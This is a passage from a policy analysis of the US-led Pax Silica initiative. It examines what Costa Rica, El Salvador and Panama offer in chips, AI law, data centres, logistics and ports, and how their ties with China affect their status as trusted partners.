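US trade policy also made investors more hesitant. The analysts in Q Costarica's *Million-dollar semiconductor investment in Costa Rica is on hold* blamed the protectionism of President Donald Trump's administration and thought the uncertainty could last for a year, or until the administration ends in 2029. The same administration created Pax Silica, which encourages companies to move production to friendly countries, while the threat of tariffs discourages them from producing outside the United States.

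The OECD started its review, *Promoting the Development of the Semiconductor Ecosystem in Costa Rica*, in 2023 and revised it in 2024 and 2025, so many of its figures describe an industry that still included Intel's plant. Its executive summary calls the country a location of interest for some of the world's largest chip firms, which is harder to accept now that the only two companies packaging chips there have decided to leave.

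Most of the OECD's recommendations are more convincing. It advises Costa Rica to improve its roads and other transport, train more people, help local suppliers and make it simpler to start a business, all of which would help whichever stage of the chip industry the country pursued next.

The case for helping suppliers is particularly strong. Excluding Intel, small and medium-sized firms' share of electronics jobs fell from 19% in 2010 to 3% in 2022. Almost all trade between electronics firms inside Costa Rica is between foreign companies. If one leaves, few local businesses have the skills or contacts to take over any of its work.

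### Workers and training

The OECD considers Costa Rica's workforce relatively skilled and experienced, which is partly due to the presence of Intel and Qorvo for nearly three decades. The supply of new workers is less secure. Costa Rican 15-year-olds score well below the OECD average in mathematics and science, and their scores have fallen. At the Costa Rica Institute of Technology, one of the main engineering universities, the OECD heard that admissions were much lower than the number of eligible students. If that is right, adding university places would produce engineers sooner than school reform could.

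The closures also left experienced technicians looking for work. A company that wanted to package chips in Costa Rica could have hired some of them in 2025 or 2026, but fewer are available as they take jobs elsewhere. Medical-device makers are the obvious alternative employers.

The newest training scheme, Skill Forward, covers semiconductors, corporate services and high technology. The Costa Rica News' *Private Initiative to Train High-Tech and Semiconductor Talent in Costa Rica* (2026) described it in November as offering specialised training and certificates. Murillo's *Iniciativa busca capacitar personal en industria de semiconductores y alta tecnología* (2026), addressed to businesses and professionals interested in applying, presented it as a way to match fast, specialised courses to companies' needs. The scheme is too new to have meaningful enrolment or job-placement figures.

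### Business services and free zones

A business-services centre does office work for a company's operations in other countries. An employee at Intel's centre might pay a supplier in Texas or organise recruitment for an office in Oregon. Amazon and Procter & Gamble also run large centres in Costa Rica, which exports billions of dollars' worth of business and computing services a year.

Some of this work supports the chip industry directly. Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-production machines, set up a services centre in Costa Rica in 2025, the year Intel announced its departure. The centre fits Helberg's "digital services" well because it serves a company that the AI supply chain depends on. AI may also change this kind of work most. AI agents can already do many routine accounting and customer-service tasks, so Costa Rica will probably need to move its staff towards engineering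 and more complicated analysis to keep the jobs.

Free zones are the main tax attraction for service companies and manufacturers. A service company in a free zone typically pays no corporate income tax for eight years, then half the standard 30% rate for another four. Most electronics firms use the scheme. According to the OECD, the share outside it fell from 62% in 2005 to 45% in 2022, mainly because firms without the tax benefits disappeared. The OECD takes this as a sign that the incentives help firms survive, though firms in free zones also tend to be larger and foreign-owned, which would help them survive under any tax system.

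The benefit is worth less to a large multinational if another government taxes the same profits up to the 15% global minimum. This may be one reason COMEX promises new incentives in its plan, some of which could focus on research and development.

### Electricity and data centres

Costa Rica promotes its clean electricity heavily. The Tico Times' *Renewable Energy Costa Rica's Secret Weapon in Global Semiconductor Race* (2024) put the renewable share of its energy at about 95%, compared with around 12% in its main competitors. The 95% must refer to electricity alone, since most of the country's cars and trucks run on imported oil. PROCOMER argued that clean power would attract chip companies that plan to cut their emissions. Intel nevertheless moved part of its work from Costa Rica to Malaysia, where fossil fuels produce most of the electricity.

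Costa Rica's electricity supply is reliable in normal years, but reports of its price conflict. A Guatemalan data-centre executive told BNamericas that electricity cost about $0.15 per kilowatt-hour in Costa Rica, half the Guatemalan price. The OECD's review of Panama found that businesses in Panama paid less than $0.20, well below the Costa Rican rate. The two sources may describe different kinds of customer, so an investor would need a quotation for a specific site.

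Dry years are the main weakness of Costa Rica's electricity supply, because dams produce roughly 70% of it. When the reservoirs run low, the state utility, ICE, burns more fuel and buys power from neighbouring countries. In May 2024, after a drought linked to El Niño, ICE announced rationing but cancelled it before it began. A large data centre would make such a shortage harder to manage, because it needs nearly the same amount of power every hour of the year.

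La República's *Limón albergaría primer data center para inteligencia artificial del país* (2026) described plans for a 42-hectare AI data centre in Limón, on the Caribbean coast. The centre could need 200 megawatts, about a tenth of Costa Rica's peak electricity demand. Panama's largest data centre has a capacity of about three megawatts. The mayor welcomed the project's potential to create jobs and revive the local economy.

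A day earlier, La Nación's *Empresa impulsora de 'data center' de IA en Limón perdió régimen* reported that the project's promoter, Quantum Development Inc., had lost its free-zone status in May but was still advertising free-zone benefits online. The company's website listed a water requirement of 350 litres per second, or about 30 million litres a day, enough for some 150,000 people at 200 litres each. The project is planned for one of the parts of the country with the worst drinking-water shortages. It should not count as Costa Rican AI infrastructure until it has permits, a water supply, a power contract and an investor.

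### Ports and the Paso Canoas crossing

Costa Rica is least suited to the logistics role. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Paso Canoas* (2025) reports that when Intel, the country's best-known technology exporter, still packaged chips there, an Intel official told the bank that Costa Rican ports could not take the Panamax ships that brought its silicon from Asia. The ships docked in Panama instead, and trucks carried the silicon over the border to Intel's plant at Belén, near San José. The official was probably thinking of the Pacific coast, because the newer terminal at Moín, on the Caribbean side, can handle large container ships.

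The trucks crossed at Paso Canoas, about 300 kilometres by road from San José. At the old facilities, drivers had to park and carry documents from counter to counter. Trucks in the region often waited six hours or more, and the queue at Paso Canoas could be seven kilometres long.

Costa Rica has since used an IDB loan to build a new border centre, with 14,000 square metres under cover and nearly 50,000 outdoors. A system reads each truck's licence plate and sends the details to the customs or immigration officer, so drivers whose papers are in order can stay in their vehicles. AI helps select trucks for closer inspection. Costa Rica and Panama plan to carry out their checks in the same building, and the IDB expects the full benefit once Panamanian officials work there too. It estimates the crossing will raise Costa Rica's trade earnings by around $95 million a year.

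Paso Canoas, which Costa Rica built before Pax Silica existed, already has much of what PaxPass would need. If Costa Rica joined Phase 2, a shipment's record could continue from Balboa across the border without a long interruption, and officers on both sides could see the same risk score. But Intel's exit removed the most suitable cargo. PaxPass could still track the electronics and medical devices that cross there, though the case for protecting AI hardware on that road is weaker than when the IDB published its account in March 2025.

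### What the government expected, and what has followed

Costa Rica formally joined Pax Silica on 26 June, according to *País se une a iniciativa para fortalecer desarrollo de tecnologías* (Murillo, 2026). Foreign minister Manuel Tovar, who had led the negotiations, headed the delegation. He said joining would bring Costa Rica closer to the United States and create opportunities for investment, economic security, good jobs and training.

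COMEX's acting minister, Arianna Arce, said it confirmed that Costa Rica was a reliable partner for high-value investment. Paula Bogantes, the science and telecommunications minister, called it international recognition of decades of work on innovation and skills, and expected more cooperation on chips and AI. None of the three named a company, a sum or a project in these statements. Their hopes closely match the goals of the 2024 plan, so the government seems to see Pax Silica as another way to pursue an existing policy.

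A year earlier, after Intel's announcement, the business federation UCCAEP complained that Costa Rica was slow to make decisions that would attract and keep investors. It wanted longer shifts on fewer days, simpler procedures, changes to the electricity system, better training and attention to the exchange rate, which affects exporters' costs. Costa Rica can change most of these by itself. Pax Silica membership may get officials more meetings with American companies, but it won't shorten permit procedures or add places at engineering schools.

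As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly attributed any new project, investment or agreement in Costa Rica to Pax Silica. Skill Forward, a private initiative, started recruiting after the summit but has no stated connection to it. The Limón data centre has no known connection either, and its promoter lost its tax status before Costa Rica joined.

Investment promotion has continued much as before. In October, PROCOMER (2026) promoted Costa Rica at SEMICON West, the chip industry's trade fair in San Francisco, as part of what it called ongoing efforts to attract investment. It had attended in 2024 with 17 Costa Rican companies and returned in 2025 with COMEX, a few months after Intel's announcement, according to PR Newswire's *Costa Rica Showcased Its Strength at the World's Leading Semiconductor Industry Fair* (2025). CINDE, a private investment-promotion agency, and the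 manufacturer East West also attended in 2025. CINDE's *Costa Rica Showcases Its Vision of Resilience and High Technology* (2025) presented the country to companies as a dependable place for sophisticated work, eight months before the government could also use Pax Silica to make that argument.

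## What El Salvador offers: AI-friendly law, public digital services and data centres

El Salvador's main asset is a government that passes laws quickly and lets AI companies use their products in its schools and public services. It has no canal or chip industry. Its best-known partners are two American companies, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, and it reached agreements with both before it joined Pax Silica. xAI announced its agreement on 11 December 2025, the day before the initiative launched.

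### What the AI law permits

On 26 February 2025, El Salvador's Asamblea Legislativa passed the *Ley de Fomento a Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías*, which President Nayib Bukele's government had introduced. The law allows anyone, Salvadoran or foreign, to develop, train and use AI in the country, subject to other laws. It also rules out special restrictions on open-source models.

Companies that join a national register and follow the technical rules get protection from lawsuits. They are not liable for errors in research or testing, provided they don't deploy the system commercially or interfere directly with users' rights. They are also not liable when somebody else misuses their product, if they can show they made reasonable efforts to meet the standards.

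The law's protection for training data is weaker than it looks. Judges should avoid ordering a registered company to stop training a model on such data, but only if the company respects copyright. If a Salvadoran newspaper asked a judge to stop a company from training on its website, the two sides would probably disagree about whether the company had met that condition.

The law also created a national AI agency, ANIA, which issued detailed rules in August 2025. Under the Agencia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial's *Disposiciones Relativas a la Implementación de la Inteligencia Artificial y Tecnologías* (2025), registration is compulsory only for organisations that let AI largely determine important decisions about people. The rules list six areas:

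- medical diagnosis and treatment
- credit and insurance
- real-time biometric identification in public places
- public powers and access to government services
- employment, where no human meaningfully oversees the decision
- education and professional licensing

The organisation using the system has to register, but a company that only supplies the model or cloud computing does not. The list covers an AI tutor that grades pupils on a large scale, but not one that only explains fractions.

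Enforcement is mild. An organisation that breaks the rules first gets guidance and at least 60 days to fix the problem. A formal notice and then an order can follow, and ANIA refers only serious and repeated violations to other authorities. Companies can also join a supervised programme to test products for 12 months without sanctions, and they can renew it once.

ANIA may not demand a company's source code, model weights or raw training data, or require outside audits of them. If people complained that a bank's AI was unfairly refusing loans, the agency could ask for performance figures and a *hash* of the training data. The hash would help show whether the bank had changed the data, but not whether the data were biased.

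The agency's rules on disclosing AI decisions are narrower than the law. Under the law, a company that uses AI commercially must tell the user if AI made or drove a decision. The rules require this only when the decision harms the person and no human has meaningfully reviewed it. A bank could therefore refuse a loan on an AI system's advice, have an employee review the refusal, and tell the customer nothing about the AI. A statute normally outranks an agency's rules, so the customer might win in court, but would first have to find out that the bank had used AI.

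The agency also has a conflict of interest because it promotes the industry it supervises. The president appoints its director for five years and can dismiss the director for causes listed in the law. A July 2025 amendment let the agency charge for services and accept private donations.

The overall arrangement is attractive to American companies because they can register without opening a local subsidiary and ANIA recognises several international standards as evidence of compliance. These include the AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, although NIST itself does not certify companies against it. The pro-growth declaration on AI policy from the June summit would require little change in El Salvador.

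### Taxes and incentives

The AI law neither taxes AI nor gives it a tax break. The main tax incentive is in a separate law, the *Ley de Fomento a la Innovación y Manufactura de Tecnologías*, which Bukele approved in May 2023. According to a US government market note, *El Salvador ICT Innovation Law*, new technology investments pay no income tax, capital gains tax, municipal tax on net assets or import duties for 15 years.

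Other schemes overlap with it. PwC's *Corporate*, a tax summary reviewed in September 2026, lists exemptions from income tax, value-added tax and municipal taxes in the free zones. The *Investment Policy Monitor* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, records a January 2026 measure for companies expanding existing investments, including makers of computers and electronics.

El Salvador's fifteen tax-free years are nearly double the eight that a service company typically gets in a Costa Rican free zone. Yet Costa Rica has attracted far more technology companies, so the tax break probably doesn't decide where they go.

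### Google and public services

El Salvador's seven-year agreement with Google dates from 2023 and covers government services, health and education. It costs the country about $500 million, according to press reports. Google also opened an office there.

The agreement has influenced legislation. The recitals of the *Ley General para la Modernización Digital del Estado* refer to an agreement with a technology company, almost certainly Google, under which the government could send the legislature any bills needed to carry out the project. This helps explain why a large company might like working in El Salvador, where Bukele's party has a large legislative majority.

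DoctorSV, a telemedicine app that uses Google's AI, is the most visible result. *Qué es Pax Silica y cómo beneficia a El Salvador con IA* (Alas, 2026) links the country's accession to Pax Silica with DoctorSV, AI in schools and Nemotron, a family of open models from the chip maker Nvidia. All three may improve Salvadorans' lives considerably, but they make El Salvador more a customer for foreign technology than a supplier.

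### Grok in the schools

The agreement with xAI has a wider reach. xAI (2025) promised to deploy its chatbot, Grok, in more than 5,000 public schools within two years and to give over a million students tutoring that adjusts to their pace. The announcement did not include a price.

The largest known sum for digital education comes from the World Bank (2026), which announced a $501 million loan in March 2026 for a reform programme running until 2031. Spread over a million students and five years, that is about $100 per student per year. The loan supports a much broader programme than Grok, and El Salvador has to repay it.

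The choice of Grok drew criticism from the start. NDTV's report on the agreement called it an "alleged 'Holocaust-denying' AI chatbot". Grok is only one of the tools in use. *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (El Salvador in English, 2026) also names Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, and describes teacher training, new materials and better internet connections as part of the same programme.

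The government started with 171 schools, where 1,198 students took PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's international test for 15-year-olds. According to Bitcoin News, they scored about as well as the average student in Germany and Sweden did in the 2022 PISA test.

This is a large claim given El Salvador's national scores. *El Salvador's Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (El Salvador in English, 2026) gives the country 385 points in mathematics, 366 in reading and 346 in science. It seems to have swapped the mathematics and science scores. It reports gains since 2022 of three points in mathematics and 12 in science, and the 2022 scores were 343 and 373, so the 2025 scores should be 346 in mathematics and 385 in science. Germany scored 475 in mathematics in 2022, so the claim would put the pilot students roughly 130 points above the Salvadoran average. Analysts often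 equate 20 points with about a year of schooling.

A gain of six school years in the six months after xAI's announcement is unlikely to be the work of any tutor, and selection is a much better explanation. The students were volunteers, only about seven per school. El Salvador in English's *Nayib Bukele* (2026) reports that the government chose the schools because they had workable conditions, including basic infrastructure. The World Bank called the results promising but warned that they don't represent the whole school system, and Bukele made much the same point.

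A fairer test would compare similar schools with and without the programme, testing the same students before and after. The expansion offers a good opportunity for this. More than 1,000 schools were using the programme by September, according to El Salvador in English's *El Salvador Expands AI Education Program to More Than 1,000 Schools* (2026), so several thousand others could still serve as a comparison group.

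xAI's education project comes closest of all El Salvador's AI projects to supplying something to the AI industry. The company expects to develop teaching methods and datasets with the government and use them to guide AI in classrooms elsewhere. Bukele called the country "a testbed for innovation". If the data prove useful, El Salvador will have contributed something of value, but the data will come from children, and the announcement did not cover who would own them or how long xAI could keep them.

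### Data centres, electricity and cables

BNamericas named Data Trust as El Salvador's first commercial data centre built to the Tier III standard. The operator of a Tier III centre can take any single piece of power or cooling equipment out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers. The usual benchmark is less than two hours of downtime a year. The standard measures reliability, not size, so a Tier III centre can be small and contain no AI processors.

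The government is also borrowing $55 million from the Inter-American Development Bank to bring its own data infrastructure up to Tier III and reduce its energy use. BNamericas suggested that Google might invest in a data centre in El Salvador, but no such project appears to have followed.

Electricity would limit anything much larger. El Salvador's peak demand is only about 1.2 gigawatts. The country's two geothermal fields, at Ahuachapán and Berlín, have a combined capacity of about 200 megawatts and provide roughly a fifth of its power. A single data centre of the size promoters proposed for Limón in Costa Rica would use all of that geothermal capacity. Geothermal plants run day and night, which suits data centres, but existing customers already use their output.

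The country's newest large power station, at Acajutla on the Pacific coast, burns imported liquefied gas and has a capacity of about 380 megawatts. It made supply more secure but exposed the country to world gas prices. Businesses pay about 15 to 20 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Each extra cent costs a data centre drawing 200 megawatts about $17.5 million a year, so a company choosing a site for a large AI centre would have strong reasons to look at cheaper places first.

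Nuclear power is a long-term hope for El Salvador. The country passed a nuclear-energy law in 2024 and signed a cooperation memorandum with Washington in early 2025, but it has no reactor. Ambassador Milena Mayorga was therefore premature when she listed nuclear energy among the areas in which the country leads the region.

Cables are another weakness. El Salvador is the only Central American country without a Caribbean coast, where most of the region's submarine cables land, so its traffic to the United States mostly goes overland through its neighbours first. Dante Pinto of the cable company Telxius told BNamericas that the country "depends a lot on the connectivity of neighboring countries". Damage in Guatemala or Honduras could therefore cut capacity in San Salvador, and a data-centre customer would have to pay for several separate routes to guard against it. The extra distance matters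 less, because it adds only a few milliseconds, which nobody using a chatbot would notice.

There seems to be no reliable count of Salvadorans trained to run data centres or develop AI. The country's most established digital export is call-centre work, which employs tens of thousands of people. Like Costa Rica's office jobs, much of this work is exposed to automation. In November 2024, the official gazette recorded permission for Concentrix, a large call-centre operator, to reduce its premises (Diario Oficial, 2024), though more of its staff may simply have been working from home.

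### Public order, the courts and investors

Bukele's government argues that it has removed the biggest obstacle to investment, which was violence. The Vicepresidencia de la República's *Memoria de Labores Junio 2025* (2026), the vice-president's annual report, credits Bukele with ending decades of violence and opening a period of security, stability and growth. The murder rate did fall, from more than 100 per 100,000 people in 2015 to about two in 2024. Gangs used to extort businesses of every size, and call-centre managers can now run night shifts with less worry about how their staff will get home.

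Foreign investment in El Salvador has changed much less than crime has. Net inflows were about $760 million in 2023 and $640 million in 2024. Costa Rica, with a smaller population, received more than $4 billion in 2024, even though its murder rate had reached a record the year before. Safety helps, but investors seem to care more about skills, suppliers and experience. The government could fairly reply that a country's reputation takes years to recover. These figures are also too early to reflect the AI law, which took effect in 2025.

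Critics object to how the government achieved this safety. In March 2022, after gangs killed 87 people in one weekend, the legislature declared a state of exception, which it has renewed repeatedly. The state of exception suspended some rights of people under arrest, including the right to be told why they were arrested. Police have since detained more than 85,000 people. Human rights groups have documented arbitrary arrests and deaths in custody, and Bukele acknowledged in 2024 that the authorities had released about 8,000 innocent people. Much of the fall in murders came before 2022, so the emergency powers don't explain all of it. The government replies that the measures broke the gangs and that most Salvadorans support them. Bukele won re-election in 2024 with more than 80% of the vote.

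Weak courts are probably the more direct problem for investors. In May 2021, Bukele's allies in the legislature dismissed the five judges of the constitutional chamber and the attorney general, and replaced them the same night. In 2025 they changed the constitution to allow unlimited presidential re-election. A company in a dispute with the government has to bring its case to courts whose most senior judges owe their posts to the governing party.

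The government's supporters see an advantage in this concentration of power, because a company that reaches an agreement with the president can expect the legislature to back it. The free-trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic also lets American investors take certain disputes to international arbitration, outside the Salvadoran courts. But arbitration can take years and cost millions of dollars, so it is more useful to the owner of a large data centre than to a small software firm. Google and xAI can negotiate directly with the presidency, so weak courts matter less to them than to the local suppliers and mid-sized investors that a technology industry also needs.

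Data protection has a similar weakness. El Salvador passed laws on personal data and cybersecurity in November 2024, and companies developing AI must follow them. ANIA and the state cybersecurity agency supervise compliance. The laws give Salvadorans more protection than they had before, but enforcement depends on government agencies being willing to act against government projects. ANIA's rules also exempt AI that supports law enforcement or national security from the duty to notify people. Because El Salvador is under emergency powers, that exemption covers some of the decisions people would most want to challenge.

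### What has followed since June

Mayorga, who announced the accession, is the most likely signatory for El Salvador. In her reported remarks, she did not promise the other members any particular service, facility or sum of money.

On 6 July, Vice-President Félix Ulloa represented Bukele at the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. According to Presidencia de la República de El Salvador's *El Salvador traza ruta hacia el futuro con IA* (2026), Ulloa said the country wanted to build its own model of AI governance, based on the AI law and ANIA. He argued for clear rules that favour innovation, and said the challenge was to create trust without slowing technical progress. He also called for transparency, respect for human rights and international cooperation to narrow the digital divide. His call for respect for human rights is hard to reconcile with the state of exception, but the rest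 of what he said closely matches the AI law.

Two meetings followed that month, but the reports of them are not evidence of new funding. The headline of Diario La Página's *El Salvador y Google establecen acuerdo para continuar desarrollo de la IA* (2026) announced an agreement with Google, but the article's summary described only a meeting with Ulloa to strengthen dialogue. A week later, an AI company met Ulloa and expressed interest in developing projects, according to Diario La Página's *Empresa de inteligencia artificial pone la mirada en El Salvador* (2026).

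The legislature took the most substantial step in September, when it approved special rules for national AI and robotics projects. According to *Proyectos de IA tendrán contratación directa en El Salvador* (Alegria, 2026), ANIA will decide which projects qualify. They can include research, data centres and projects with foreign financing, and some may already be under way. Under certain conditions, the government can award contracts for them without an open competition. The rules also make it easier to hire foreign specialists.

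Direct contracting could save months on a project that only one company can deliver. It also makes it harder to tell whether the government paid too much or favoured a friend. ANIA now promotes AI, supervises it and selects the projects that qualify for faster contracts, so publishing those contracts would be a valuable safeguard.

None of these steps has a stated connection to Pax Silica. As of early December 2026, no project, investment or agreement under the initiative in El Salvador had appeared in government statements, the Salvadoran press, the new legislation or the State Department's funding documents. El Salvador is also not on the department's list of priority partners, so it has no clear route to money from the PaxPass award.

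## What trusted status asks of governments with ties to China

Washington expects Pax Silica's members to keep states it distrusts, above all China, from controlling sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. This condition applies to every role Helberg offered the three countries, because a port, a phone network or a data centre is less useful to the United States if a Chinese company runs it. But Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador all have diplomatic relations with Beijing, and companies from China or Hong Kong have run ports, equipped phone networks or built public buildings there.

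### What is written and what is only expected

Signatories of the *Pax Silica Declaration* accept the importance of cooperating to enforce "our respective policies" on protecting technology and infrastructure. The word "respective" limits this duty considerably, because each government enforces its own rules. A government with no rule against Chinese port operators therefore has nothing to enforce against them. The Declaration also does not define "undue" influence or name any forbidden suppliers.

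The strictest written rule applies to the American organisation that wins the PaxPass award. US grant regulations normally bar recipients from spending federal money on certain equipment from five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the camera maker Hikvision. The recipient therefore couldn't use the award to install Hikvision cameras in a Colón warehouse, though the warehouse could presumably keep any it already has.

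| Expectation | Status for the three countries |
|---|---|
| Cooperate on enforcing national rules that protect technology and infrastructure | A statement of intent in the Declaration |
| Keep certain Chinese equipment out of PaxPass purchases | A US grant rule, binding on the recipient |
| Protect ports and logistics platforms jointly | In a second declaration, which none of the three has signed |
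| Remove Chinese port operators or exclude Chinese 5G suppliers | Not in either declaration |
| Break with Beijing or recognise Taipei | Not in either declaration |

The unwritten expectations matter more than the table suggests, because Washington has other ways to press governments to meet them. It can refuse visas, threaten tariffs and decide which countries get projects.

### The San Francisco Declaration

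On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories want to protect two categories of asset. *Sensitive technologies* include goods, software, knowledge and manufacturing capacity that a hostile buyer could use for military or economic advantage. *Critical infrastructure* includes ports, terminals, communications, energy networks and the digital platforms that coordinate them.

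By that definition, the Balboa terminal is critical infrastructure, and PaxPass would be too. The signatories are also concerned about unauthorised exposure of the data passing through such systems.

They proposed five working groups, on:

- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation along the AI supply chain
- "safe harbours" and supply-chain security hubs
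- the security and resilience of AI

Panama, Costa Rica and El Salvador did not sign the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the signatories as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom.

The three absences probably reflect seniority more than reluctance. Seven of the ten had signed the original Declaration at the launch. The other three appear to have been the next to join. In a speech at the Hudson Institute, Helberg had just welcomed Qatar and the Emirates and expected India the following month. The signing also took place at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat.

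More governments may have signed since. The Chinese news report *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (凤凰网, 2026) said that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. Bureaucracy Times counted ten signatories in an article published on 3 December, but the article is datelined 17 November, so it may not include later signatures.

According to the same Chinese report, the signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint limits on exports to China. The declaration therefore imposes no ban that the three countries could break. Their absence could still reduce their influence. Panama is an obvious candidate for a supply-chain security hub, but it may have to accept other governments' definition of one.

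### Relations with Beijing and Taipei

All three countries used to recognise the government in Taipei as the government of China. Costa Rica switched to Beijing in 2007, Panama in 2017 and El Salvador in 2018. After El Salvador's switch, the United States recalled its senior diplomats from Panama and El Salvador for consultations, although it had recognised Beijing itself since 1979.

Trade with China is lopsided. In 2024 Costa Rica bought more than $3 billion of Chinese goods and sold China roughly $400 million. El Salvador bought more than $2.5 billion and sold less than $100 million. Chinese customs data show exports to Panama of more than $10 billion a year, but this overstates what Panamanians buy because it includes goods for re-export from Colón and ships registered under Panama's flag.

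Chinese money has mostly come as loans, gifts and construction contracts. A Chinese state bank lent Costa Rica about $395 million to widen the highway to Limón, and a Chinese company did the work. Chinese builders also won the contract for a fourth bridge over the Panama Canal. A contractor that finishes a road and leaves has much less control over it than a company that operates a port for decades has over the port, so total Chinese involvement is a poor guide to whether a country meets Washington's condition.

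These figures also help explain why the three governments could join Pax Silica. They buy from China but depend more on the United States as a customer, and China would hurt its own exporters if it stopped selling to them. Panama is more exposed than the other two because cargo to or from China makes up around a fifth of the canal's traffic.

Taiwan also takes part in Pax Silica, but seems not to be a signatory. ORF America counts 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, and the 24 countries and the EU add up to the 25 signatories that ITIF counted in August. Taking part alongside Taiwan doesn't oblige Panama to recognise Taipei, just as shared membership of the World Trade Organization doesn't.

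PaxPass could make the relationship more delicate. Taiwan is on the State Department's list of possible partners for the second phase, and many of the servers PaxPass is supposed to track are shipped from there. Panama's customs service might then need a standing arrangement to exchange records with Taiwan's. Beijing generally tolerates trade with Taiwan but objects to official agreements, so the two services might prefer to exchange records through the American operator.

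### The ports at both ends of the canal

Panama made the biggest change. On 23 February 2026, four months before Panama joined Pax Silica, its government occupied the container terminals at Balboa and Cristóbal (The Maritime Executive, 2026). Panama Ports Company, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, had run them since 1997.

The legal case began with an audit by the comptroller general, Anel Flores. The Maritime Executive reported that Flores alleged missing payments, accounting errors and "ghost concessions", and put the government's losses at about $1.2 billion since 1997, including $300 million from 2021 onwards. Flores challenged the contract in court. In January the Supreme Court struck down the law that approved it and a 2021 extension, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

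The ruling took effect when the official gazette published it. According to the maritime publication Riviera, that same day Panama's maritime authority took temporary control of the terminals' movable equipment, and the state approved 18-month contracts with two new operators. APM Terminals, part of the Danish group Maersk, got Balboa, and TIL, the terminal company of the Swiss-based shipping line MSC, got Cristóbal. The country's other three main container ports already had American, Taiwanese and Singaporean operators, so no company from China or Hong Kong now runs any of the five.

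CK Hutchison called the decision legally baseless and contrary to earlier rulings on similar contracts. It said it had invested more than $1.8 billion in the terminals, according to The Tico Times (2026). The company and its supporters can also point out that the decision came after President Donald Trump had claimed that China controlled the canal and threatened to take it back. But the audit gave Panama its own reasons, and American pressure doesn't show that the court got the law wrong.

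Beijing's conduct provides some of the best evidence for the American worry. When CK Hutchison agreed to sell its ports to a group that included the US investment firm BlackRock, the Chinese government halted the deal, even though CK Hutchison is a private company and the terminals were outside mainland China. If Beijing could hold up that sale, it could plausibly influence other decisions about the ports, although this is far from proof that it ever interfered with a ship or container in Panama.

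The dispute has become expensive. gCaptain's *CK Hutchison Seeks $1.5 Billion for Loss of Panama Assets* (2026) describes three cases:

| Who is claiming | Against | Amount |
|---|---|---:|
| CK Hutchison, under an investment treaty | Panama | more than $1.5 billion |
| Panama Ports Company | Panama | at least $2 billion |
| Panama Ports Company, in London | Maersk | not given |

The two claims against Panama may overlap, since both concern the same terminals. They are also large compared with what buyers would have paid for those terminals. The sale covered 43 terminals for more than $19 billion, and the two in Panama made up about 4% of the value, or roughly $800 million. That price suggests why arbitrators might award much less than claimed, though it doesn't measure legal damages. Winston Ma, a law professor quoted by gCaptain, thought a financial settlement was the most likely outcome.

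In the London case, Panama Ports Company alleges that Maersk worked with the Panamanian state to replace it, according to JURIST's *Hong Kong multinational brings arbitration proceedings against Maersk*. Panama is hiring the law firm Hogan Lovells to defend it against CK Hutchison. La Prensa's *MEF pagará $3.8 millones a firma internacional por arbitraje con CK Hutchison* (2026) puts the fee at $3.8 million. La Estrella de Panamá's *Panamá contratará a la firma Hogan Lovells para arbitraje de CK Hutchison* (2026) reports that the case will follow United Nations arbitration rules.

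The temporary contracts run out around August 2027. If the State Department signed a PaxPass award in mid-December 2026, they would expire only eight months into the pilot. The recipient could spend those months connecting its software to Maersk's and MSC's systems, then have to start again with another operator. Maersk wants to stay and has asked the government to set a calendar for the permanent tender, according to La Estrella de Panamá's *Maersk ratifica su interés de operar de forma permanente los puertos* (2026). President José Raúl Mulino has said Panama will not grant another exclusive concession of the old kind.

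The canal authority plans two more terminals, at Corozal and Telfers. La Estrella de Panamá's *El Canal proyecta dos nuevos puertos y descarta, por ahora, asumir otros* (2026) puts their cost at $2.6 billion and their capacity at up to 6 million TEU a year, or about 60% of what Panama's ports handle now. The authority expects to name the prequalified companies before the end of 2026. Its choice will test Panama's policy better than the court ruling, because the government can decide in advance what kind of owner it will accept.

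Panama has loosened its ties with China without cutting them. It was the first Latin American country to join the Belt and Road Initiative, China's infrastructure programme, but Mulino announced Panama's withdrawal in February 2025. In July 2026, just after the Pax Silica summit, a new Chinese ambassador arrived hoping to deepen relations, according to a headline beside Panamá América's *El Canal de Panamá recibe documentos de las empresas interesadas* (2026).

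### Costa Rica's 5G rules

Costa Rica restricted Chinese suppliers almost three years before it joined Pax Silica. In 2022, criminals had used ransomware, software that locks data until the victim pays, to cripple the finance ministry and other agencies. In March 2023, the White House announced security assessments, training and tools to help the government recover (White House, 2023).

In August 2023, Costa Rican President Rodrigo Chaves issued a decree on the security of 5G and later mobile networks. It barred operators from using suppliers from countries that had not joined the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. China had not joined, so the decree excluded Huawei without naming it. The state utility, ICE, had bought Huawei equipment for its earlier networks.

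The convention is an odd test of whether equipment is safe, because it helps police in different countries investigate computer crime and share evidence but sets no standards for phone masts. India, now a member of Pax Silica, had not joined the convention either, so a Costa Rican regulator who applied the decree literally could have to turn away a supplier from a country Washington calls trusted.

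The government argues that a supplier's home country matters because of what its laws can compel the supplier to do. An operator can inspect a mast today, but the manufacturer will send software updates for years, and any of them could add a hidden weakness. This is a reasonable argument for looking beyond the hardware, but it would better support a rule about foreign governments' powers over companies than a rule about one treaty.

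Huawei challenged the decree in Costa Rica's constitutional and administrative courts. It argued that the government was discriminating against it because of its nationality, without technical evidence that its equipment was unsafe. Costa Rica still auctioned 5G frequencies in January 2025. If a court struck down the decree, Costa Rica would remain a member of Pax Silica but would lose the main national policy it could offer to enforce.

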